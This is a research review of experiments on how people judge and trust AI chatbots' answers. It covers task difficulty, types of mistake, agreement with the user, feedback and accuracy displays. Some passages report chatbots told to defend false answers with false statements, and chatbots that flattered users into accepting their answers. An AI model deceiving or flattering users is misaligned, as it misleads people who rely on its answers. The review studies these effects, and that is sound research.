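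How misleading projection is depends on the model and the task. The flat pattern comes from a 2023 model on school mathematics, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that it holds for AI in general, though they cite later work in which AI systems still failed at things people find simple. On other tasks, what is hard for people may be closer to what is hard for AI. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar response to difficulty in content moderation dilemmas, which involve deciding which posts a website should remove. Even there, people and AI could make mistakes on different cases.

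### Learning from sixty answers

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under some conditions, experience never corrects a user's mistaken assumption about which tasks are difficult for an AI. In their theorem, the user is certain that one ability explains all of the AI's results and that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people. If the AI beats people on hard tasks, she concludes that it has more ability than they do and so must also beat them on easy tasks. If it does worse than people, she stops using it for anything. Whatever she sees, she never settles on using the AI for one kind of task and people for the other, even when that would be best.

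They tested a milder version of this prediction in August 2024. Participants worked through 60 mathematics questions, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each question, they chose whether an AI or a random person would answer it, and then learned whether the answer was right. The AI got 66% of both kinds right, while people got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. These are the number of right answers they could expect out of twenty:

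| Final choice | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| AI for hard questions, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| People for both | 10.1 |
| AI for easy questions, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the other 58, the researchers called it a "black box" and described it without human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds of question, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was less common in the Morgan group, at 55% compared with 73%. The human-like presentation seems to have encouraged people to think that an AI that is better at hard mathematics must be better at all mathematics.

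The size of this effect is uncertain. The black-box description lowered people's expectations of the AI before they began, though the difference in how many chose it for everything remained when the researchers adjusted for this. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants in the black-box group chose the AI for both kinds, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets by school level the second time because, they suggest, many of those earlier participants had misjudged which set was harder. Using the AI for everything also meant losing only about one right answer in twenty, so participants had little reason to avoid it.

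Even with Morgan, most people ended up using the AI only where it was better. But they had seen up to thirty results of each kind, with the two kinds clearly labelled and every answer marked right or wrong. A chatbot user who has seen only one boiler diagnosis would find it much harder to discover that her assumption about difficulty is false.

### A parenting chatbot's mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a stock of questions with approved answers, and displays the answer to that match. Its mistakes are therefore good answers to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable mistake, while a comparison of baby food brands would be an unreasonable one.

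The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which two parents asked the same thing in different words and both got useless answers. They chose five pairs in which other parents had rated the two answers equally useless but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other.

Next, 905 parents and expectant parents each read five conversations. Everyone saw the same three useful answers first. The last two answers were useless, and one group saw the reasonable mistakes while the other saw the unreasonable ones. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the unreasonable mistakes, and their trust ratings fell 75% further. When the researchers offered a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles, 39% of the group that had seen unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other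 group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the unreasonable-mistakes group (roughly 6 people) and 3.3% of the reasonable-mistakes group (roughly 15) used Dewey.

Both groups had seen three hits and two misses, so users who only kept count would have ended with the same level of trust in either group. The participants clearly also paid attention to the kind of mistake. Vivid memories can't be the main reason, because they gave their ratings immediately after reading each answer. They may have reasoned that a person who recommended baby food to someone shopping for a car seat would be incompetent, so a chatbot that did the same must be too.

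Dreyfuss and Raux note that this inference was wrong about Dewey, since parents found most of its answers very useful. But the participants had seen only five of those answers, and an absurd mistake could well be a sign of a worse system in general. The experiment is stronger evidence that people judge a chatbot by human standards than that they are foolish to do so. It also varied only the failures. An equivalent test of successes would give two groups equally useful answers, with one group's answers much more impressive than the other's.

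### Which questions people connect

Mathematics questions differ mainly in difficulty, but chatbot users also move between subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use what they have seen of a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, to predict whether it will answer other questions correctly. They call this pattern the human generalisation function. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

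When the researchers paired questions at random in a pilot study, most answers did not change people's estimates. So they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple formula based only on whether the model's answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about. For instance, a correct answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to affect expectations about arithmetic.

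BERT predicted that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers deliberately included many pairs that changed people's minds in its training data, but the gap between them matches what participants did. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. People were unlikely to expect more of a model on a complex chemistry question after it answered a basic question about colours correctly, but were more likely to change their minds if it got the basic question wrong, as the table of strong and weak advisors implies they should.

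These results count against the idea that people readily infer general ability from one success. Most successes on one question did not change people's expectations about an unrelated question. Users who see no connection between boilers and medicines might not carry trust in an advisor from one topic to the other. However, the participants had nothing at stake in the answers they saw. A success that solved a real problem of their own might have raised their expectations on more topics.

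Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model could serve people worse. Suppose a user has one question each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. The user realises this and asks it only the arithmetic question, so she gets one right answer and no wrong ones. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. She sees it handle the harder calculus and assumes it can do all three, so she gets two right answers and one wrong one. If a wrong answer harms her as much as a right one helps her, the two models are equally useful. If it harms her more, as it might with questions about medicines, she is better off with Model A.

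To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared eight of them, including GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate people's expectations, then scored how well those expectations matched what each model got right and wrong. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, the worst (0.466). For users who required 99%, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379).

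That reversal doesn't show that people would come to more harm by using GPT-4. At the 99% threshold, each wrong answer has 99 times the weight of a right one, and each model's score is divided by the total weight of its own answers. The result is almost exactly the average doubt people would have about the questions the model got wrong. They would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about a 61% chance on the ones it failed. GPT-4 gets almost no credit for failing fewer questions. The scores show that people could foresee GPT-4's mistakes no better than a much weaker model's.

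All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and people in 2026 use far more capable ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain could be easier or harder to foresee. Users' expectations may also have changed with experience, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such judgements again over time.

### Ten answers instead of one

A more recent experiment tested whether failures on easy tasks still reduce reliance more than failures on hard ones when users have seen a longer record. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each of which would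 earn them 50 cents if drawn correctly. The last column below gives the most that chance would be worth, on average, if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the accuracy seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, but the bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had good reason to bid below the full value, since they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, but this doesn't explain why the drop was so small. If they had expected to succeed only 60% as often as in the demonstration, their bids should have fallen from 27 cents to 15.

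Participants bid an average of 23 cents on the tool after seeing it make errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. The difference was not significant, although the researchers had predicted that easy errors would do more harm. This result may still be compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that participants lost more confidence after an easy failure. All the bidders had seen the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, so those who saw it fail on easy ones had also seen it succeed on more of the hard ones.

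Suppose that a strong tool draws 90% of easy diagrams and 50% of hard ones correctly, while a weak tool draws 50% and 10%. A hard success is then five times as likely from the strong tool, and an easy failure is five times as likely from the weak one, so a user who sees both should not change her estimate of the tool's ability. A hard failure is 1.8 times as likely from the weak tool and an easy success 1.8 times as likely from the strong one, so these cancel out too. In the Rasch model, the simplest model test designers use to estimate ability, only the number of right answers ever affects the estimate when everyone has faced the same questions. Someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool might therefore have bid the same amount in both groups.

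The way participants learned about the errors may also have mattered, although this is conjecture. Before they bid, they saw a summary of the ten attempts, including the percentage of errors. They may have based their bids on that percentage and paid less attention to which diagrams had gone wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had no such percentage. Running the bidding experiment with and without the summary would test this explanation.

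Some participants seemed to mind the easy errors. Their ratings of how useful AI is fell further after easy errors than after hard ones, although bids did not. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones, but this finding was exploratory and not predicted. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users can accept an AI with weaknesses that humans don't have if those weaknesses are easy to learn. For example, people rely on calculators without expecting them to hold a conversation.

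### Trust that carries over to the next task

In an experiment on multi-task interaction by Biswas and colleagues, 240 participants moved between tasks with one simulated AI. Each did ten trials of each of three tasks in random order, for 7,200 trials in all. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

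Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. Other things being equal, when a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, her estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this may be because certain people give high ratings to everything, but the lower figure comes from an analysis that partly allows for such differences. When the researchers left participants' earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted starting estimates on the next. Since the order of the tasks was random, this suggests that experience with the AI caused at least some of the carry-over.

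Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. This seems too strict, since a user who sees an AI get seven out of ten grammar questions wrong has some reason to suspect that it is a poor system overall. Whether a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in ten is too much depends on how strongly accuracy on one such task correlates with accuracy on another in real AI systems, which the experiment did not measure.

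Judging an AI's ability on one kind of task from its performance on another can be useful to people who have no other evidence. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 people judged an AI's labels for familiar and unfamiliar shapes or animals, such as a horse and a markhor (a wild goat), without being told which labels were right. When the AI began to mislabel the familiar ones, participants also agreed with it less on the unfamiliar ones. That is sensible if the AI's accuracy on the two kinds rises and falls together, but misleading otherwise. However, these participants judged the AI on questions they could have answered themselves, rather than on a feat that impressed them.

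Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. This suggests that distrust can spread between algorithms, but it gives no reason to think that trust would spread after one algorithm's impressive success.

Within each task, participants in the multi-task experiment moved their estimates only about half as far as the counting rule required. At that rate, five hits in a row would take the user with a prior of 8 hits and 2 misses from 80% to only 83%, instead of the 87% the rule gives. This is evidence against the idea that a few cases easily sway users. Participants' existing trust in automation mattered more. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust was associated with a starting estimate about 8 percentage points higher, more than twice what those five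 hits would add.

Errors in participants' replies about how they would react to a hit or a miss could have made their updating look slower than it was. The half rate is also an average over routine answers, so it could hide a strong reaction to a rare, spectacular answer. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did react strongly to a single hard success, but they had only that one result to go on. The researchers also asked them for the same estimate just before and just after it, which may have prompted them to change it.

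Slow updating makes it harder for a few successes to build trust, but it also preserves trust that users already have, including trust carried over from a task the AI was good at. Suppose the user who expects 80% accuracy starts on the grammar questions and sees the AI get three right and seven wrong. The counting rule would lower her estimate to 55%. If she updated half as much, she would still expect the AI to be right about 68% of the time.

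## How chatbot users judge answers they cannot check

In most of the experiments so far, participants found out which answers were right. A user who asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together usually doesn't find out. If she takes both and feels fine, the chatbot may have been right, or it may have missed a danger that harms one person in fifty. If she believes the answer was right, it is an apparent hit, whether or not it was correct. Since she can't check the answer, she has to judge it by other signs, such as whether it matches her own view, how fluent and confident it sounds, or whether the chatbot praised her question.

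### Scoring an advisor by agreement

Suppose a user gets 60% of two-option questions right and an advisor gets 90% right. She counts the advisor as right whenever it agrees with her. On average, 100 questions turn out like this:

| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 54 (agree) | 6 (disagree) |
| User wrong | 36 (disagree) | 4 (agree) |

Suppose a user judges an AI advisor's answers to 100 questions by whether they match her own. They match on 58, so she puts the advisor's accuracy at 58%, when it is actually 90%. Four of the 58 answers she counts as right are wrong, and 36 of the 42 she counts as wrong are right. If she knows that she is right 60% of the time herself, she will think the advisor is slightly less accurate than she is.

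Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the general formula:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the user's accuracy and b is the advisor's. The formula assumes independence, which here means that the advisor is right 90% of the time both on the questions the user gets right and on those she gets wrong. If the advisor shares her mistakes, agreement can make it look better than it is. An advisor with exactly her knowledge and misconceptions would be right 60% of the time, but she would score it at 100%.

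Even when the advisor's errors are independent of the user's, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. This user would agree with a 60% accurate advisor 52% of the time, only six percentage points less often than with the 90% accurate one. She would need about 280 questions for that gap to be twice the typical sampling error. If someone told her the right answers, she could compare the advisors' accuracy directly and would need about ten. A user who is right half the time learns nothing about accuracy from agreement, because she will agree with every independent advisor half the time.

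She can do better by counting only the questions she feels sure about. If she gets 95% of those right, she will agree with the 90% advisor on 86% of them. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something similar, changing their opinion of an advisor more when they are confident in their own answer. This helps only if people are more accurate when they are more confident.

In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. On each trial they answered, received advice from one of four simulated advisors, and answered again. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest got no feedback on individual answers. The more accurate advisors had more influence in both groups, and feedback made no significant difference. Participants were right about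 71% of the time, so by the formula the better advisors would have agreed with them on about 62% of trials and the worse ones on 54%. Each participant got advice from each advisor about a hundred times, far more often than most users ask a chatbot the same kind of question.

Advice that began "I'm sure" also influenced people more than advice that began "I think", although two of the advisors were no more accurate when they sounded sure.

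The second experiment, with another 46 people, removed the independence. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, and another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, participants rated the advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings most, but frequent agreement still raised them.

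People may also seek out advisors who agree with them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, analysed data from 360 people across nine experiments. Participants got to know two simulated advisors and then chose which to consult. When one advisor was more accurate and the other agreed more often, participants who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely between people.

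Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that judging an AI by how often it agrees with them can lead people to rely least on the AI that could help them most. In the first of three experiments, 301 people read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether a dater would want to see their date again. They then saw an AI model's prediction and could change their own. People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 profiles, but the majority's prediction was right on only 14. Each person in the experiment saw one of three models, which were all right on 14 of the 20 but matched the majority's prediction on 8, 14 or all 20.

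On the six profiles that most people got wrong, the model that agreed least was right every time and the one that always agreed was wrong every time. Participants then made ten harder predictions, for which all three models gave identical advice. Those who had seen the model that always agreed were the most likely to switch to its advice, and those who had seen the model that agreed least were the least likely. Participants also guessed that the models that agreed more were more accurate. In a second experiment, with 466 people, agreement no longer had a significant effect on reliance once participants learned the model's overall accuracy.

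### A chatbot that was always right or always wrong

A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer, which might help users spot errors or might lead them to accept errors. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments with two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball would be rougher than the Earth shrunk to the same size. They wrote the questions to be hard, and students in the first experiment got 49% right.

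The 123 students in that experiment answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 (a guess) to 100 (certain). Each student then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false statements if necessary. She had answered the first four questions confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The chatbot agreed with her on two of these and disagreed on the other two. After each discussion she gave a final answer and learned the correct one. The fifth question was one she had been especially unsure of, and the chatbot always disagreed with her first answer.

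The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The table shows how many students ended up choosing the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| Chatbot's record in the first four discussions | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

The chatbot's record made a large difference when students got feedback and none when they didn't. Even with feedback, most students followed a chatbot that they had just seen give four wrong answers in a row, though they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

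The behavior behind the 61% figure is less irrational than it looks. The full-score user, with a prior of 8 hits and 2 misses, would still give the chatbot a 57% chance of being right after four misses. The average confidence rating of 21 on the fifth question corresponds to about a 60% chance that the student's own first answer was right, so the choice was close to a toss-up. A student with a weaker prior should have chosen the option the chatbot did not recommend, because when an advisor is usually wrong on two-option questions, the other option is usually right.

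The second experiment also gave students little to learn from. Jones and colleagues deliberately had the chatbot agree with students twice and disagree twice in every group, so a student who judged it by how often it agreed with her first answers would have rated a chatbot that was always right the same as one that was always wrong. Users who ask about subjects they know well might learn something even without feedback, because a better chatbot would agree with them more often. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, which puts them in a position more like these students'.

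The students noticed some signs of error. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the first four discussions, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. At the end, they also estimated that the accurate chatbot had made fewer errors. Yet this did not make them more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer in a disagreement, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

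### When users are sure of their own answer

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in other ways. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also changed the fifth question to the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had no conversation and saw only a static hint, a single message that named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

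| | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant, so there is no good evidence that students preferred the chatbot that was always wrong. The advisor's record again influenced students when they received feedback. This happened with both hints and conversations, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Conversation made the advisor more persuasive overall, with 42% of students giving up their answer, compared with 17% for hints.

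The 67% who followed the reliable chatbot into an error may have been reasoning well. Their average confidence on the fifth question was 95 out of 100, which would normally be a good reason to ignore even a very accurate advisor. But feedback had just shown them that two of their four confident answers were wrong, while the chatbot had been right all four times. By then, the full-score user would put the chatbot's accuracy at 86% and would have good reason to rate her own confident answers much lower. The researchers had arranged a record that was misleading on the last question.

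Confidence did more to protect people from being misled than to stop them from being corrected. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would persuade about 82% of people whose first answer was correct if their confidence was 50, and 60% if it was 90. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%.

People gave only 21% of their first answers with a confidence of at least 90, and 45% of those answers were wrong. A user who judged a 90% accurate advisor by how often it agreed with these confident answers would estimate its accuracy at 54%. Students who said they knew a lot about a subject were no harder to persuade on it, but those who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat more resistant.

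### Does reliance only fall?

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the share of students who accepted the always-right chatbot's answer when it differed from their own rose from 80% in the first discussion to 95% in the fourth. Over the same discussions, acceptance fell from 77% to 54% for the chatbot that was right half the time and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. The researchers conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it instead of gaining it, but the rise for the always-right chatbot suggests that successes can increase trust as well as preserve it.

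The 15-point rise amounts to only about three students, because the group had 42 and the chatbot disagreed with only about half of them in any one discussion. But acceptance also rose after a perfect record in the other two experiments with feedback. In the third experiment, it went from 74% to 90% over the first four discussions, and in the fourth, from 83% in the first discussion to 90% in the fifth, though neither change was significant. The comparison in the fourth understates the gain, because the chatbot defended true answers more often in the first discussion than in the last. When Jones and colleagues used a fairer starting point, the increase was from 74% to 90% and just reached significance, but with another adjustment it fell just short.

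Successes can also do less to raise reliance when users already rely heavily on the chatbot. Students who were unsure of their own answer followed the chatbot about 90% of the time before they knew anything about its record, which left little room for successes to raise that rate and much more for failures to lower it. Students who were sure of their answer followed the chatbot less than half the time without feedback and 67% of the time after four confirmed successes. Some of that increase may have come from lost confidence in their own answers. But students who saw four confirmed failures had also learned that two of their confident answers were wrong, and only 21% of them followed the chatbot.

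These results support part of the claim that a few successes build trust. Four confirmed successes can be enough to make people give up an answer they feel sure of, but unconfirmed successes had no such effect on the fifth question in either of the two experiments that gave no feedback. The evidence does not show that any one success stood out in students' memories, and the session was too short for them to forget much.

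### Good explanations and flattery

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The advisor was either the chatbot or another participant, and was right in either all or half of the first four discussions. Human advisors also had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. All 263 people who received advice got feedback. The researchers did not tell them what kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to the chatbot guessed that it was an AI.

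Across all five discussions, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The chatbot's advantage was there from the start. When the advisor disagreed in the first discussion, 83% accepted the chatbot's answer and 50% the human's. These are the results for the fifth question, on which the advisor always disagreed and was right half the time:

| Advisor's record | Chatbot | Human |
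|---|---|---|
| All four right | 90% | 51% |
| Two of four right | 55% | 45% |

A perfect record greatly increased reliance on the chatbot but hardly affected reliance on the human advisor. People estimated similar error rates for human and AI advisors with perfect records, so they had noticed the humans' accuracy, but they didn't consider the humans more reliable because of it.

The human advisors' explanations may be the reason. When defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". It is sensible to suspect luck when someone reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. A good explanation suggests that the advisor will be right again, so the same number of successes can justify more trust. This could also help explain why one well-argued diagnosis of a boiler fault would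 impress a user more than several answers without explanations. However, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of explanations. People may also expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, which would make its record a better guide to its future answers.

Explanations can also help people detect errors. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded students without feedback in 81% of disagreements when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Static hints persuaded them in 25% and 32%, respectively. Students could partly tell good arguments from bad ones on questions they felt sure about, but a static hint gave them only an answer, with no argument to examine. On the fifth question in the first two experiments, where students were unsure, true and false answers were about equally persuasive.

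Of the tactics the researchers examined, flattery was the most closely linked to users accepting the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot's first message flattered the user, the odds that she would end up accepting its answer were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for how she had opened the conversation. That would raise a 70% chance of acceptance to about 85%. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and a chatbot may flatter people who already seem open to persuasion. The effect could also vary as companies change their models, since GPT-5 flattered users in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

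These experiments made it harder than usual for users to judge answers. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend false answers, and users can look things up or ask the chatbot to reconsider. The students had five short conversations in a single session and earned nothing for being right. Both models are also older than the ones most people use in late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes may be no easier to detect. The finding most likely to apply to ordinary use is that people need to know which answers were right before they can use a chatbot's record as a guide.

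### Feedback does not always improve judgement

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each estimate what the couple had decided.

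Neither kind of explanation reliably made people move further towards the AI's estimate. Feedback did, but it made their final estimates only slightly more accurate. With feedback, people more often moved past the AI's estimate or away from it. People who followed the AI and then found that their own first estimate had been closer trusted the AI much less on the next couple of estimates and often went against its advice.

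This may be because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If an AI correctly gives ten couples a 70% chance of a second date, three will typically still not want one. A user who treats each of those three as a mistake will lose trust in a good forecaster. The feedback from Jones and colleagues was much easier to interpret because every answer was either right or wrong.

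Feedback outside the laboratory is often even less clear. The boiler might have started working again without the chatbot's advice, so even a confirmed success may not show that the advice worked. Some feedback also depends on whether the user takes the advice. If she ignores the diagnosis and calls an engineer who replaces the whole boiler, she will never find out whether the chatbot was right. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that cannot learn how a rejected applicant would have done. A user who distrusts a chatbot may therefore miss the successes that would change her mind, while one who trusts it sees more of the results.

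Users can also check answers on some subjects more easily than on others. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of questions about household repairs right and 70% of questions about medicines. A user who finds out the results only for repairs could count them accurately and still overestimate the chatbot on medicines, expecting 90% of those answers to be right too.

### What chatbot users report

Studies of everyday use show where some of this trust comes from, though they rarely trace it to particular answers. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 153 Chinese middle-school students, along with interviews. The students mostly used chatbots for schoolwork, such as finding information and improving their writing. The interviews suggested that they trusted chatbots fairly highly, overestimated how well they understood AI, and were influenced by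 social media. In the survey, students who described themselves as better at coping with stress trusted chatbots more. None of this depends on how often a chatbot had been right, so some differences in trust probably come from users' personalities and what they hear from others.

Some people also use chatbots for companionship, where answers are often neither right nor wrong. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reviews research on users of Replika, a chatbot designed for social conversation. In one long-term study, users came to trust it more and tell it more about themselves. In another, they described receiving emotional support and feeling understood. Such users may have good reasons to value the chatbot, but feeling understood is poor evidence that its factual advice is correct, for example about which medicines are safe to combine.

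Fabes and colleagues also point out that a chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, so after hundreds of conversations she is partly responding to something she has shaped. If it adapts to her opinions as well as her tastes, its answers will no longer be independent of hers. It would then agree with her more often without becoming more accurate, and if she judged it by agreement, she would think it was getting better.

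The same framework lists "critical incidents", such as breaches and surprises, among the factors that may change how a person relates to a chatbot over time. This resembles the idea that a few memorable events shape trust, but Fabes and colleagues offer it as a starting point for research and present no new data. A search in December 2026 found no diary or log study that recorded which of a chatbot's answers users cited as reasons for trusting it.

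A diary study could fill the gap. For a month, users would note each answer that raised or lowered their trust, and whether they had tried it out, looked it up, already believed it or just found it convincing. Experts would then grade the answers without seeing the users' notes. The study would show how many of the answers that users counted as successes were correct, and whether answers they had checked affected their trust more than those they had only found convincing.

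## Showing users an overall accuracy figure or a running score

A user who can't tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones could still judge it if someone else marked its answers and showed her the results. A stated accuracy figure, such as "right on 90% of 5,000 test questions", comes from a test on questions other than hers. A running score, such as "15 of your 20 answers were right", counts the right and wrong answers to her own questions. A marked history lists the chatbot's past answers to her with a tick or a cross beside each.

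These displays address different premises of the claim that trust comes from a few memorable successes:

| Display | What it could correct | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated figure | Selective memory, undetected misses | Decide whether her questions resemble the test questions |
| Running score | Selective memory, undetected misses, unequal weighting of hits and misses, order effects | Work out which subjects the advisor is good at |
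| Marked history | Selective memory, undetected misses, the belief that one success shows general ability | Weigh the hits against the misses |

A running score counts the brilliant boiler diagnosis as one answer out of twenty, but only a marked history would show the user that none of the twenty was about medicines. The claim also assumes that she will act on what she learns, which no display can ensure.

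### Measuring whether a display helps

An accuracy display should lower users' trust in a poor advisor, so higher trust is not a sign that the display works. Suppose one chatbot is right 60% of the time and another 90%, and users see 100 answers from each. Adding a display changes the share of answers they accept from 75% to 62% for the first chatbot and from 80% to 88% for the second. Suppose also that users can't tell either chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and that their own answers are right 70% of the time.

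| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance | 77.5% | 75% |
| Gap in acceptance between the two chatbots | 5 points | 26 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 38 | 34 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 150 | 33 | 34 |
| Final answers that are right | 74% | 76% |

With the display, users distinguish much better between the chatbots, as the gap in acceptance shows. Average acceptance hardly changes, so a researcher who measured only that would miss the effect. Users' decisions improve only a little. Overreliance falls by about four answers, underreliance rises by about one, and final accuracy goes up by less than two points.

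The gain is small because these users accept each chatbot's answers about as often as those answers are right. They could instead be right 80% of the time by rejecting everything from the 60% chatbot, which is less accurate than they are, and accepting everything from the 90% one. A larger gap in acceptance is therefore good evidence that users have noticed a difference in quality, but researchers also need to count the mistakes.

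Trust ratings can fail to reflect a change in behaviour. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people 20 rain forecasts each and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. After each forecast, participants saw whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system. Each of five groups saw forecasts produced in a different way. Participants' decisions followed the forecasts most closely when the percentages had been adjusted for the way people tend to misjudge probabilities. Trust ratings showed no apparent difference between the groups, even though one group saw outcomes drawn at random, which made its forecasts worthless. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

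### Test results and the user's own cases

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared a stated accuracy figure with a score from the user's own cases. In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made forty predictions in a speed-dating task like Lu and Yin's, and could change each one after seeing a model's prediction. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of other cases, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same forty predictions from the model.

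Halfway through, a screen showed each person how many of the first twenty predictions she and the model had each got right. The model's accuracy was always 80%. The screen worked like a running score that updated only once, since it gave totals without marking individual answers.

Before this screen appeared, people in the 90% and 95% groups followed the model more often than the others did. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4%. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

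People in every group agreed with the model more often after seeing its score, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had got only 80% right. This is probably because they had also seen their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. Among those who had read that the model was 60% accurate, 146 people had scored above that figure but below the model's actual 80%, and their switch rates rose by 11 to 15 percentage points.

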